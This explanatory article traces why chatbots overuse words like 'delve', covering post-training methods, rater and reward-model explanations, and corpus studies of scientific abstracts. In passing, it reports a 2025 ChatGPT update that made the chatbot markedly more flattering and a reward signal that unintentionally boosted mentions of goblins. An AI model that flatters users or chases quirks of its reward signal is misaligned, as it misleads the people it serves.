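# Why Chatbots Overuse Words Like "Delve": Annotator Dialect, Rater Preference and the Reward Model

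## How a chatbot acquires a writing style

"This study **delves** into the **intricate** relationship between sleep and memory, **underscoring** the need for further research." Chatbots such as ChatGPT often produce sentences like this one when asked for scientific prose. The three words in bold were ordinary English long before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but chatbots use them more often than people do. For *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) had ChatGPT write nearly 10,000 scientific abstracts and counted 183 uses of "delves" per million words. Abstracts in PubMed, a large database of biomedical research, averaged 0.3 per million over half a century. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* also lists "resonate", "navigate" and "commendable", which have the same semi-formal sound. Since 2023, many such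 words have also become much more common in scientific papers, most likely because scientists write with a chatbot's help.

Chatbots' overuse of words like "delve" is odd because a language model is first trained to reproduce the patterns of human writing. If people rarely write "delves", something must make the word more common between the collected text and the finished chatbot. Training has several steps, and the words come from a different source at almost every one.

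### From the base model to example answers

A chatbot begins as a base model, which its developers train only to predict the next word of a large body of text, much of it from the internet. The words at this step come from everyone whose writing is in the collection. To produce a sentence, the base model assigns a probability to each possible next word, the software draws one, and the process repeats. Suppose that after the words "This study" the base model gives "examines" a probability of 5 in 100 and "delves" 1 in 1,000, because writers used them there in roughly those proportions. (The figures in this running example are invented.) Because a base model does little except continue text, it may well follow a question with more questions.

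Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training, the name for all later training. OpenAI published an influential recipe for this, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), some months before it released ChatGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. These contractors were annotators, people paid to write example answers or to judge a model's answers.

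The annotators first wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and OpenAI trained its base model, GPT-3, to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts in all. This step is called supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, and it trains the model directly on the annotators' own wording. If a few of them like to begin a summary with "This study delves into", the probability that the model writes "delves" goes up, say from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000.

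Annotators no longer write all of the example responses used to fine-tune chatbots. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explains a faulty ChatGPT update, describes fine-tuning on ideal responses "written by humans or existing models". A newer chatbot can therefore learn to overuse "delve" from an older one's responses, without any annotator writing the word.

### Choosing between two answers

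In the next step people stop writing and start choosing. A rater is an annotator whose task is to say which of two or more answers is better. Take a request to summarise a paper on sleep in one sentence, and two answers that the fine-tuned model has produced:

- This study delves into the link between sleep and memory.
- This study examines the link between sleep and memory.

The model produced both words, and raters can only favor words that the model already produces. They choose between whole answers, which usually differ in many ways at once. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, which yields between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. The raters agreed with one another 73% of the time, so the result for a good share of pairs depended on who was judging. With that much noise, a slight preference for one word is very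 hard to see. If 100 raters compared the two sentences about sleep and 55 picked "delves", few of the 55 would report any fondness for the word.

Asking people to judge every answer in training would be slow and expensive, so the developers use a reward model, which gives each answer a score meant to predict how much raters would like it. They adjust the model until its scores reproduce the raters' choices as well as possible. In Ouyang and colleagues' version, the difference between two scores represents the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first answer to the second. If the "delves" sentence wins by 55 votes to 45, the odds are 1.22 to 1, and it should score 0.2 higher. If the raters split evenly, the two scores should be equal.

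In practice, raters don't give reasons for their choices, so the reward model can give a higher score to any feature that separates winning answers from losing ones. If the answers with "delves" also tended to be longer or better organised, the model may reward the word partly for their length or organisation. Reward models also predict raters' choices imperfectly. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, fitted reward models to four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters whose judgements were used in the fitting and 69.6% of the choices of the others. The small gap suggests that the scores reflect tastes the raters shared. But the company had recruited and screened all five groups in the same way, so the test cannot show whether raters hired elsewhere would share those tastes.

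In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts for this stage and no human judgements. The words now come from the chatbot itself, and the reward model's scores determine which become more common. Each time a sentence gets the extra 0.2 for "delves", that word becomes slightly more probable and "examines" slightly less. A penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model limits this change, and its strength largely determines how big a habit a small difference in score can produce.

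The whole procedure, from the raters' choices through the reward model to the final training, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers can repeat it by collecting new comparisons on the newest model. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that it trains the model to follow the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their annotators and researchers.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), showed that developers can train the chatbot directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. For each pair of answers, DPO raises the probability of the chosen one and lowers that of the rejected one. It makes the largest adjustments for pairs that the chatbot still ranks the wrong way round, and, like RLHF, it limits how far the chatbot moves from its starting point. In the running example, each vote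 for the "delves" sentence directly makes "delves" more probable and "examines" less so. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under a standard model of how people choose, DPO has the same goal as RLHF, with the chatbot's own probabilities acting as an implicit reward model. Optimisation may therefore still enlarge a small preference, even without a separate reward model.

RLHF and DPO are forms of preference tuning, which is post-training on judgements of which answer is better. Meta used DPO for its Llama 3 models, whose outputs supply much of the experimental evidence about these words.

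### Judges other than human raters

The 2022 training recipe had one source of reward, a model of what about 40 people liked, while current chatbots have several. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), preference judgements and rubrics (lists of criteria for grading an answer) are the main kinds of feedback in post-training on tasks where no program can check the answer.

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it combines signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's published rules of conduct and liked by users. The relative weight of these signals affects the result. In April 2025 an update to ChatGPT added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the chatbot became much more flattering. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that limited flattery. A favourite word could spread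 in the same way if one signal raises the score of answers that contain it and the other signals do not affect it.

Other models now do much of the judging. The DPO data for Olmo 3, a family of models with unusually open documentation, show how far this can go. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks the data down into 125,000 pairs built by a rule of thumb, 125,000 pairs judged by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations. For the first group, according to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers pair a decent answer with a deliberately worse one, on the theory that the contrast matters more than the quality of either. Nobody compares the wording of the two, so if the model behind the better answers happens to write "delves" more often than the model behind the worse ones, DPO will still teach the word.

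In its public summaries of the current Claude models, Anthropic (2026) likewise lists synthetic data from other models as training material. It says post-training aims to make the assistant's behaviour match the values in a written constitution.

The vocabulary of a chatbot released in 2026 may come from the preferences of people who judged a different chatbot's answers years earlier, which complicates any explanation that starts from annotators. Outsiders can rarely trace this influence because companies do not disclose who their raters are or which fine-tuning steps they use, as Juzek and Ward complain.

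### Three explanations and what they predict

The dispute over "delve" is mostly about where in this sequence the preference for the word begins, and where it grows.

According to the dialect explanation, chatbots picked up these words from the regional English of their annotators. Companies often hire annotators where labour is cheap, and Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, names Nigeria, Kenya and the Philippines as countries with known annotator communities. In 2024 a journalist made the widely repeated suggestion that "delve" is an everyday word in Nigerian business English. If so, Nigerian annotators would use it in their example answers and find nothing strange in it when comparing answers. The word could therefore enter a chatbot's style through either SFT or preference tuning.

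The rater-preference explanation holds that raters slightly favour answers containing words like "delve", wherever the raters come from. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose that this preference is too slight to have been noticed but becomes entrenched when training applies it at scale. They plausibly suggest that a rater who skims unfamiliar text under time pressure may treat certain words as a sign of quality, because judging the words is quicker than judging the content. They also note that raters tend to be young and that most of these words were already becoming more common before chatbots, so the raters' age could matter too. They leave the cause of the preference open and list regional dialect as one possibility.

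The third view, the reward-model explanation, is that the reward model or the optimisation creates or magnifies a preference that people hold weakly or not at all. This has happened in at least one well-documented case. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' increasingly frequent mentions of goblins to a reward signal designed to encourage a playful style, which tended to score answers higher if they contained "goblin" or "gremlin". The company had not intended to reward these mentions. The case shows that the mechanism exists, but not whether it also produced "delves", a word from a quite different register and an earlier generation of models.

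The three views lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Which speakers use the words most? | Which raters prefer them? | Does the model's habit exceed the raters' preference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect | Speakers of the annotators' regional English | Raters who speak that English, more than other raters | It need not; the habit should resemble the annotators' own usage |
| Rater-preference | No particular region | Raters from any country, by a small margin | Somewhat, since training entrenches a slight preference |
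| Reward-model | No particular region | Perhaps none | Yes, by a wide margin |

The last column separates the views less clearly than the other two columns do, because Juzek and Ward's version of the rater-preference explanation already includes some magnification and so differs from the reward-model explanation partly in degree. The clearest evidence for the reward-model explanation would be a word that the reward model scores highly even though raters do not favour it at all.

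All three explanations can be partly true. Nigerian raters might favour "delves" by 55 to 45 because the word is familiar to them, other raters might favour it by 52 to 48 because it sounds learned, and a reward model fitted to both groups might exaggerate their preference. Evidence that raters prefer the word is therefore not evidence against exaggeration by the reward model, or vice versa.

Post-training may also not be the whole story. Juzek and Ward's list of candidate causes in their 2024 paper includes four that do not involve annotators:

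- **Training text.** The words may be rare in published abstracts and still common in whatever text the base model learned from.
- **Architecture.** Something in the design of the neural network may favour some words over others.
- **Algorithms.** The same could be true of a component such as the tokeniser, which cuts text into the pieces that the model processes.
- **Genre.** A request for scientific prose may call up words that the model associates with science.

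They found no evidence for the first three, though they suspect that training text and the design choices have some influence. The fourth would be an incomplete explanation, because the association between science and "delves" would itself need a cause. Similarly, architecture and algorithms might explain why a model overuses some words, but probably not why it overuses these particular ones.

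## The surge of excess words in scientific writing

To explain why chatbots favour certain words, we first need to know which words they favour and how far those words have spread. Scientific abstracts are useful for this because databases hold millions of dated examples from long before ChatGPT. In an early count, Gray (2024), in *ChatGPT "contamination"*, tracked 36 words and found that the share of papers with "intricate" rose 117% between 2022 and 2023. The share with "commendable" rose 83%, and the share with "meticulous" rose 59%.

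Gray started from words that other people had already identified as typical of ChatGPT, and so could not discover new ones. Some of the 36 words, such as "innovative" and "versatile", had also been rising steadily for years, so part of their increase in 2023 continued that trend. Later researchers addressed both problems by searching the whole vocabulary and comparing each word's frequency with its own earlier trend.

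### How to measure an excess

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, borrowed their method from studies of excess mortality, which compare deaths in a pandemic year with the number expected from earlier years. They applied it to 15.1 million English-language PubMed abstracts from 2010 to 2024.

The team measured a word's frequency in a given year as the share of that year's abstracts that contain it at least once. They treated every form as a separate word, so "delve" and "delves" were counted separately. They also deleted copyright notices, citation instructions and similar text from about 287,000 abstracts, because a journal that started printing such a line in 2024 would otherwise produce a false surge. The main analysis covers the 26,657 words that appeared in more than one abstract in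 10,000 in both 2023 and 2024.

Next they estimated how common each word would have been in 2024 if its earlier trend had continued. They took the change from 2021 to 2022 and extended it for two more years:

expected share in 2024 = share in 2022 + 2 × (share in 2022 − share in 2021)

They left out 2023 because chatbots might already have affected it. If a word became rarer between 2021 and 2022, they used its 2022 share as the expected share, which keeps the expected figure high and the measured excess low. Suppose a word appeared in 10 of every 1,000 abstracts in 2021 and 11 in 2022. Its expected share for 2024 is 13 of every 1,000.

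Kobak and colleagues then compared the observed share with the expected share using the gap (observed minus expected) and the ratio (observed divided by expected). They need both because either one alone would miss many of the interesting words. A word that goes from 0.1% of abstracts to 1% has a ratio of 10 but a gap of only 0.9 percentage points, while a word that goes from 50% to 60% has a ratio of only 1.2 but a gap of 10 points.

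Among the rarer words, "delves" had a ratio of 28.0 in 2024, "underscores" 13.8 and "showcasing" 10.7. Common words with large gaps included "potential" (5.2 points), "findings" (4.1) and "crucial" (3.7). "Potential" and "findings" account for far more of the change in scientific prose than "delves" does, though few readers would notice anything odd about either word.

A word counted as excess if its gap was above one percentage point or its ratio passed a limit, which was lower for more common words. For a word that appeared in one abstract in 10,000, the limit was 2. The team chose these thresholds so that most words in the years before the pandemic would fall well below them.

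### A surge of style words

By this standard, 2024 had 454 excess words. The previous record was 190, in 2021, when the Covid-19 pandemic dominated biomedical research. Counting the different forms of each word as one reduces the totals to 343 for 2024 and 180 for 2021.

Earlier surges had obvious causes. "Ebola" was 9.9 times as common as expected in 2015, and "zika" 40.4 times in 2017. The pandemic brought "coronavirus", "lockdown" and "remdesivir", some of them more than 1,000 times as common as expected. All of these are content words, which describe a paper's subject. Kobak and colleagues sorted all 900 excess words from 2013 to 2024 into content words and style words such as "notably", without looking at the year each had surged. The pandemic's excess words were almost entirely content words, and content words were mostly nouns. In 2024, 379 of the 454 excess words were style words,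 and two thirds of those were verbs.

When a word surges in scientific writing, the usual reason is that scientists have something new to write about, such as a new disease. Nothing that biomedical researchers studied in 2024 required them to write "notably" or "showcasing", so the surge in these words must come from a change in how they wrote. That alone does not identify chatbots as the cause.

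### The share of abstracts that chatbots helped to write

The gap for a style word also gives a minimum estimate of how many authors used a chatbot. In 2024, the share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected from the earlier trend. PubMed adds about 1.5 million papers a year, so that is about 78,000 extra abstracts with the word. If chatbots are responsible for all of them, chatbots worked on at least 5.2% of abstracts. The real share should be higher, because a chatbot can revise an abstract without adding "potential", and some of the abstracts it revises would have contained the word anyway.

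Combining several words raises the minimum. Adding up their separate gaps would count many abstracts more than once, so Kobak and colleagues instead asked what share of abstracts contained at least one word from a set, and compared that with the share expected from 2021 and 2022. They built two sets with no words in common:

- The rare set contains 291 style words, each found in fewer than 2% of abstracts. It gave a gap of 13.6 points.
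- The common set contains just ten: "across", "additionally", "comprehensive", "crucial", "enhancing", "exhibited", "insights", "notably", "particularly" and "within". It gave a gap of 13.4 points.

Averaging the two gives the published estimate that chatbots processed at least 13.5% of abstracts from 2024, or about 200,000 papers a year. For comparison, the gap for a set of four pandemic words ("covid", "pandemic", "coronavirus" and "sars") peaked at 6.9 points in 2021.

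Many articles quote a lower figure of 10%, which comes from an earlier preprint of the study, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2025), with data only up to the end of June 2024. The same ten common words gave a gap of 11.0 points in that data, so most of the difference probably reflects growing use of chatbots in the second half of 2024 rather than a better choice of words to track.

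Calling 13.5% a lower bound assumes that direct chatbot use accounts for the whole gap. The method cannot distinguish a scientist who pastes in a chatbot's sentence from one who has picked up "crucial" from frequent reading. Kobak and colleagues expect this borrowing to be much smaller and slower than direct use, which seems reasonable for 2024 but will become less so every year.

The minimum varies widely between groups. It was about 5% for authors in the United Kingdom and Australia, and about 20% for those in China, South Korea and Taiwan. It was 7% for *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* taken together, 25% for the open-access journal *Sensors*, and 41% for papers on computation from China. Authors who write in a second language have more reason to ask for help, but Kobak and colleagues point out that native speakers may use chatbots just as often and be better at spotting and deleting the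 excess words. They argue that the true share across biomedicine may be closer to the highest minimums, above 30%. This is more speculative, because it assumes that the groups differ mainly in how well they hide their chatbot use, when some may simply use chatbots more.

An older estimate, from Cong and Zhu's *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing* (2024), used classifiers instead. Cong and Zhu had GPT-3.5 revise abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, trained 48 classifiers to tell the revised versions from the originals, and ran them on more than 620,000 papers from arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review. By the end of 2023, the classifiers marked about 22% of abstracts in computer science as revised, 10% in physics and 3.5% in mathematics. They scored above 96% on the usual measures of accuracy, but errors of a few percent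 could still explain much of the mathematics figure, though they would matter little for computer science.

### Narrowing the list to 21 words

By design, the excess-word method uses no chatbot-written text, so it doesn't require guessing which chatbot scientists use or what they ask it to do. But a word can qualify even if no chatbot favours it. Juzek and Ward added a comparison with chatbot text, and their three-step filter produced the list of words that most of the later experiments rely on.

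Juzek and Ward started with 26.7 million PubMed abstracts, about 5.2 billion words, and measured each word's occurrences per million words, counting repeats within an abstract. About 7,300 words differed significantly in frequency between 2020 and 2024. Juzek and Ward went through these in order of percentage increase, largest first, and each independently judged whether the increase had an obvious explanation. They excluded words with an obvious explanation, such as "omicron" and "metaverse", kept those they disagreed on, and stopped once they had 50 words.

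Second, to find out which words ChatGPT overuses, Juzek and Ward drew 10,000 abstracts from 2020 at random and had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise each in a couple of sentences. They then gave it each summary and asked for a scientific abstract of about 200 words, to imitate a researcher who gives the chatbot notes and asks for a draft. ChatGPT declined a few requests, which left 9,953 abstracts to compare with the human originals.

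Finally, they kept only the words that ChatGPT also used significantly more than the human authors did. Of the 50 candidates, 21 passed and became the focal words. This step was necessary because some words had surged that ChatGPT is not known to favour, such as "mash", whose use had risen tenfold.

"Delves" had the steepest proportional rise, from 0.21 occurrences per million in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. "Showcasing" went from 0.59 to 8.79, "boasts" from 0.11 to 1.15 and "advancements" from 12.49 to 47.17. The list counts each form of a word separately, so the 21 focal words come from only 14 dictionary words, and four of the 21 are forms of "delve".

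The list ranks words by percentage increase, which favours words that were very rare to begin with, so common words such as "potential" and "across" had little chance of appearing on it. Even at its 2024 rate, "delves" appeared in only about one abstract in 360, assuming an average of 195 words per abstract and that no abstract used it more than once. The focal words are best seen as the noticeable part of a much wider shift.

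The evidence is also stronger for some words on the list than for others. "Surpasses", for example, occurred fewer than ten times in the roughly two million words of ChatGPT's abstracts. All the abstracts came from one model and one pair of prompts, whereas many scientists write their own draft and ask only for corrections. The list therefore works well as a set of test words, but not as a complete account of what chatbots overuse.

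### Words that were already rising

Juzek and Ward noticed that almost all of their focal words were already rising before ChatGPT, and a larger group of terms shows the same pattern. *Delving Into PubMed Records* (Matsui, 2025) tracked 135 words and phrases that earlier studies had linked to chatbots, alongside 84 stock phrases of medical writing, such as "cohort study" and "primary outcome", in PubMed records from 2000 to 2024. The stock phrases stayed roughly level. The suspected chatbot terms began to climb steeply in 2020, well before ChatGPT, and climbed even faster in 2023 and 2024.

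One possible reason for the early rise is older writing software. Matsui notes that the translation service DeepL and the grammar checker Grammarly spread at about that time, but also that most research finds such tools make vocabulary simpler and more uniform. Kobak and colleagues' data show no comparable surge of style words between 2020 and 2022, which Matsui takes as a sign that these tools had little influence. The early rise is compatible with those data because when a word's use climbs steadily, its expected frequency climbs too, so it never counts as an excess word, however much its use has grown since 2000.

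Part of the pattern comes from how researchers chose the words. Juzek and Ward ranked words by their growth from 2020 to 2024, which includes nearly three years before ChatGPT. Many of Matsui's terms came from studies that had selected them because they were becoming more common. Both methods favour words whose use was already growing.

Even so, some of the early growth is real, and two figures for "delves" give a rough idea of its size. In Juzek and Ward's data, the word's rate in 2024 was about 68 times its rate in 2020. In Kobak and colleagues' data, it was only 28 times the rate they expected from the trend of 2021 and 2022. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the teams used different units and Juzek and Ward's data end in May 2024. But they suggest that "delves" would have become perhaps two or three times as common between 2020 and 2024 if the earlier trend had continued.

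Scientists were using these words more often before chatbots accelerated the trend. Any theory that treats the words as foreign to ordinary scientific English has to explain that earlier rise. Matsui suggests that the trend first entered the training text of later models, and that RLHF then amplified it. The corpus data are compatible with this idea but cannot test it.

### Are chatbots really the source?

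The sudden rise after ChatGPT's release and the match with its own vocabulary make a strong case that chatbots are responsible, and the way these words appear together is further evidence. If "underscore" and "pivotal" had spread independently, a paper with one would be only slightly more likely to contain the other. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) measured correlations between such words in the full text of papers. They ranged from 0.004 to 0.063 in 2022, when the presence of one word barely predicted the others, and from 0.230 to 0.449 in 2024. The words now tend to appear together, as one would expect if they have a common source.

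The differences between fields are also consistent with chatbot use. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, examined the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. Vocabulary changed most in computer science and least in mathematics, the fields where Cong and Zhu found the most and least chatbot use.

In *Large language models reshape the language of science*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analysed 21.36 million abstracts from January 2020 to November 2024, measuring general properties of the prose rather than counting marker words. In 2024 the vocabulary became markedly denser, with longer words and a larger share of nouns, verbs and adjectives, while sentence structure became simpler. An experiment provides more direct evidence. The researchers had GPT-4o polish 1,000 abstracts by authors in China from 2020, before ChatGPT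 existed. The polished versions differed from the originals in the same direction as papers from 2024 differ from earlier ones. Results were similar with other chatbots, other prompts and abstracts by native English speakers.

The change was greater among authors in China than among those in Britain and the United States. Lin and colleagues compared 2.47 million papers by authors with Chinese names at Chinese institutions to 331,000 by authors with English names at British and American ones. In 2024, the average word in the first group's abstracts grew by 0.1 characters relative to the second group's. Names and affiliations are crude guides to a person's first language, but the polishing experiment does not depend on them. It shows that chatbots can produce the shift, but not how much of it they caused.

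Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, are more cautious. They fitted trends to 638,937 papers posted on arXiv and its medical counterpart medRxiv up to April 2026, allowing both the level and the slope to change in November 2022. They then tested whether that date was special by repeating the analysis with false dates between 2018 and 2021. In abstracts on artificial intelligence, the rise of "across" seemed to speed up at every false date, by 2.98 to 4.80 standard deviations a year, compared with 6.10 at the true date. (The standard deviation is that of the monthly figures before November 2022.) The true date gave the largest change in 19 of 20 such comparisons.

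Hubarava and Ineichen read the results for the false dates as signs of an earlier drift. They may overstate it, because a trend line that runs from 2018 to 2026 also includes the surge after 2022. They decline to attribute the changes to chatbots, and mention machine translation, editorial habits and fashion as other possible causes. These may well have contributed, but none of them easily explains why so many style words jumped together within two years, or why ChatGPT overuses the same words.

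Corpus studies of this kind cannot show why chatbots prefer these words. They record finished papers, and the curve for "delves" would look the same whether the preference began in the annotators' English, in the raters' choices or in the reward model. Abstracts from South Korea contain more of these words than abstracts from Australia, but that difference is evidence about who uses chatbots and how closely they edit the result, not about whose English the chatbots learned.

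### What has happened since 2024

"Delve" itself is becoming less common. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) found that its frequency in arXiv abstracts began to drop soon after people publicly identified it as a ChatGPT word in early 2024. In the full texts Bekkerman and colleagues studied, it was nearly absent before 2023, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025. Hubarava and Ineichen found the same rise and fall in preprints.

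Most of the other words that surged have not since dropped, as "delve" has. Bekkerman and colleagues tested 14,484 dictionary words for a change of trend after 2022 and found that 796 surged, only 71 rose and then dropped, and 199 declined. "Underscore" surged the most. The next table shows the PubMed rates of six focal words from Juzek and Ward and what later happened to the same words, in any form, in other collections of papers.

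| Focal word | Per million words, 2020 | Per million words, 2024 | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 0.21 | 14.38 | Peaked in 2024, fell sharply in 2025 (Bekkerman and colleagues) |
| intricate | 6.22 | 44.22 | Rose, then dropped (Bekkerman and colleagues) |
| realm | 2.25 | 10.85 | Rose, then dropped (Bekkerman and colleagues) |
| underscores | 4.50 | 45.19 | Surged, with no drop by 2025 (Bekkerman and colleagues) |
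| emphasizing | 8.30 | 41.27 | Surged, with no drop by 2025 (Bekkerman and colleagues) |
| aligns | 1.55 | 5.68 | Sustained rise in preprints to April 2026 (Hubarava and Ineichen) |

Plainer words are also becoming less common. "Good", "show", "happen", "bigger" and "kind" top Bekkerman and colleagues' list of declining words. The affected words are still only a small part of scientific vocabulary, and the team found that most other long-term trends in scientific writing continued.

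Mostly the notorious words receded, while less conspicuous ones kept spreading. Geng and Trotta found that "significant", which ChatGPT also favours, went on rising in arXiv abstracts while "delve" fell. They suggest that authors have learned to select from a chatbot's output or edit it. The chatbots may also have changed, since *Beyond Via* (2026) reports that newer models have largely stopped using "delve" and "intricate". Word counts cannot separate the two causes, because a published abstract doesn't show which of the chatbot's words its author removed.

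A minimum estimate of chatbot use based on the marker words of 2024 would shrink as authors and developers removed those words, even if more scientists used chatbots than ever. Geng and Trotta recommend paying more attention to words that were already common, which authors are less likely to notice and remove. For example, "across", one of Kobak and colleagues' ten common markers, was still becoming more frequent in 2026 in all four groups of preprints in Hubarava and Ineichen's data.

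The surge later reached other languages too. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) applied the excess-word approach to Korean abstracts, using the trend from 2018 to 2022 as the baseline. It found no excess in 2023. In 2024 the Korean verbs for "explore" and "promote" were twice as common as expected, and in 2025 the verb for "shed light on" was 2.7 times as common as expected. A plain verb meaning "look into" fell from 6.8% of abstracts in 2020 to 1.3% in 2026. Annotators' regional English could not have supplied these Korean words directly, but a chatbot that learned to prefer scholarly-sounding verbs in English might carry that preference over into Korean.

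## Which stage of training adds the words

Researchers can trace where a chatbot's vocabulary came from by comparing it with earlier versions of the same model, but not by counting words in published papers. If a base model writes "delves" about as often as people do and the finished chatbot writes it far more often, the extra uses must come from post-training. Some developers also release copies saved partway through post-training, so researchers can compare one step with the next.

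### Did ChatGPT learn the words from its training text?

Juzek and Ward (2024) checked whether the focal words are simply common in the training text. They compared ChatGPT-3.5's abstracts with four large collections of mostly human writing, namely arXiv abstracts, PubMed abstracts, Wikipedia pages and the Leipzig Corpora Collection, which is mainly news. The table gives occurrences per million words for six of the 21 focal words.

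| Word | ChatGPT-3.5 | arXiv | News | PubMed | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 183.2 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| intricate | 163.0 | 17.9 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 2.1 |
| underscores | 60.4 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| realm | 10.7 | 11.5 | 9.2 | 2.3 | 8.5 |
| boasts | 5.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| surpasses | 4.0 | 11.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

ChatGPT used "delves" 57 times as often as even the arXiv authors did. Juzek and Ward conclude that the training text probably does not contain an unusual number of focal words. Their figures support this for all but four of the listed words. "Boasts" is more common in news than in ChatGPT's abstracts, and "realm", "surpasses" and "surpassing" are more common on arXiv. ChatGPT used each of these a couple of dozen times at most, so its rates for them are imprecise. Because the arXiv averages run to August 2024, they include some papers that ChatGPT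 helped to write, so human authors' own rate for "delves" is probably below 3.2.

The four collections stand in for ChatGPT's training text, which OpenAI has not published. That text presumably also includes books, blogs, advertising and other genres, and "delves" may be more common in some of them. But frequency alone could explain the habit only if the word were dozens of times as common in the whole training text as in arXiv abstracts, which is hard to believe.

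A more serious gap in the argument is that it ignores context. "Delves" could be rare in the training text as a whole and still be a likely choice after "This article", if most of its uses occur in summaries that open that way. Counts over a whole corpus would miss this, and they can be a poor guide to what a model will write in a particular situation. For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 language models to pick a word, and 46% of the answers were "serendipity", which ranks 113th by frequency in ordinary text among the 122 different words the models gave.

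Testing a base model directly accounts for context, because its predictions reflect everything it has learned about which words follow which.

### Testing Llama before and after post-training

ChatGPT's base model is not available for such tests, so Juzek and Ward turned to Llama 2, which Meta released both as a base model and as a chatbot. They gave each version 10,000 human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewritten versions, and calculated the per-word entropy:

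H = −(1/L) × Σ p(x) log p(x)

Here L is the length of the text and p(x) is the probability that the model assigns to x as the next word. Entropy is higher when the model spreads its probability more evenly among the candidate words. With natural logarithms, entropy is 0 when one word has all the probability and 1.39 when four words each have a probability of 1/4.

Juzek and Ward treat a high value as a sign that the text surprises the model. Strictly speaking, entropy measures how uncertain the model is before each word, and surprise would depend on the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. The two usually rise and fall together. The results for Llama 2 and two later generations were:

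| Model | Human abstracts, base | ChatGPT's abstracts, base | Human abstracts, chatbot | ChatGPT's abstracts, chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 1.616 | 1.633 | 1.051 | 0.886 |
| Llama 3 | 1.862 | 1.928 | 1.174 | 1.165 |
| Llama 3.1 | 1.854 | 1.838 | 1.731 | 1.653 |

Post-training lowered every model's entropy, or uncertainty, on both human and ChatGPT abstracts, but lowered it more on ChatGPT's. In Llama 2, entropy fell by 0.565 on the human abstracts and by 0.747 on ChatGPT's. The base model and the chatbot have the same architecture and share many algorithms, so Juzek and Ward infer that architecture and algorithms are not the main cause of the overused words, and that fine-tuning and RLHF may be.

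The later models show the same pattern more weakly, with an extra drop of 0.075 in Llama 3 and 0.062 in Llama 3.1. The Llama 3.1 base model already predicted ChatGPT's abstracts with slightly more certainty than human ones, possibly because its training text, which Meta collected later, contained more chatbot writing.

The test is weak evidence about "delves" because it averages over every word in the abstracts, and hardly any of them are focal words. The 21 focal words make up about 1,100 of every million words in ChatGPT's abstracts, or one in 900. For them alone to explain Llama 2's extra drop, the entropy at each one would have to fall by about 165, but the highest possible value at any position is around 15. Almost all of the drop must come from other features of ChatGPT's prose, such as its sentence structure or its transitions. Juzek and Ward acknowledge that they cannot tie the result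 to the focal words. The test does show that post-training moves Llama towards ChatGPT's general way of writing, which may or may not include its vocabulary.

### The words that Llama gains

In their 2025 study, Juzek and Ward instead counted words in text generated by two versions of Llama 3.2, Base and Instruct (Meta's name for the version after post-training). They took 10,000 PubMed abstracts from 2020, dropped those with fewer than 40 words, and had both versions continue each of the remaining 9,853 from its first half. GPT-4o removed repeated sentences and chatty comments from the continuations, which left 2.3 million words by Base and 2.2 million by Instruct. The researchers grouped the forms of each word, so that "delve" and "delves" counted as one, and looked for words that Instruct used significantly more often than Base.

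They found 814. These had the largest percentage increases:

| Word | Per million, Base | Per million, Instruct | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced (adjective) | 0.6 | 51.4 | 8,343% |
| nuance (verb) | 0.6 | 39.0 | 6,302% |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 4,794% |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 | 3,194% |
| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 | 3,124% |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 | 2,829% |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 | 2,591% |

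The percentages are less precise than they look. A rate of 0.6 per million corresponds to about one occurrence in all of Base's output. If Base had used "nuanced" twice, the increase would have been about 4,100% instead of 8,343%. Of the 19 words in the published table, 14 have this minimal rate in Base's output, so their order is largely due to chance. The increase in "nuanced" is still real, because Instruct used the word roughly a hundred times, which is too many for chance to explain.

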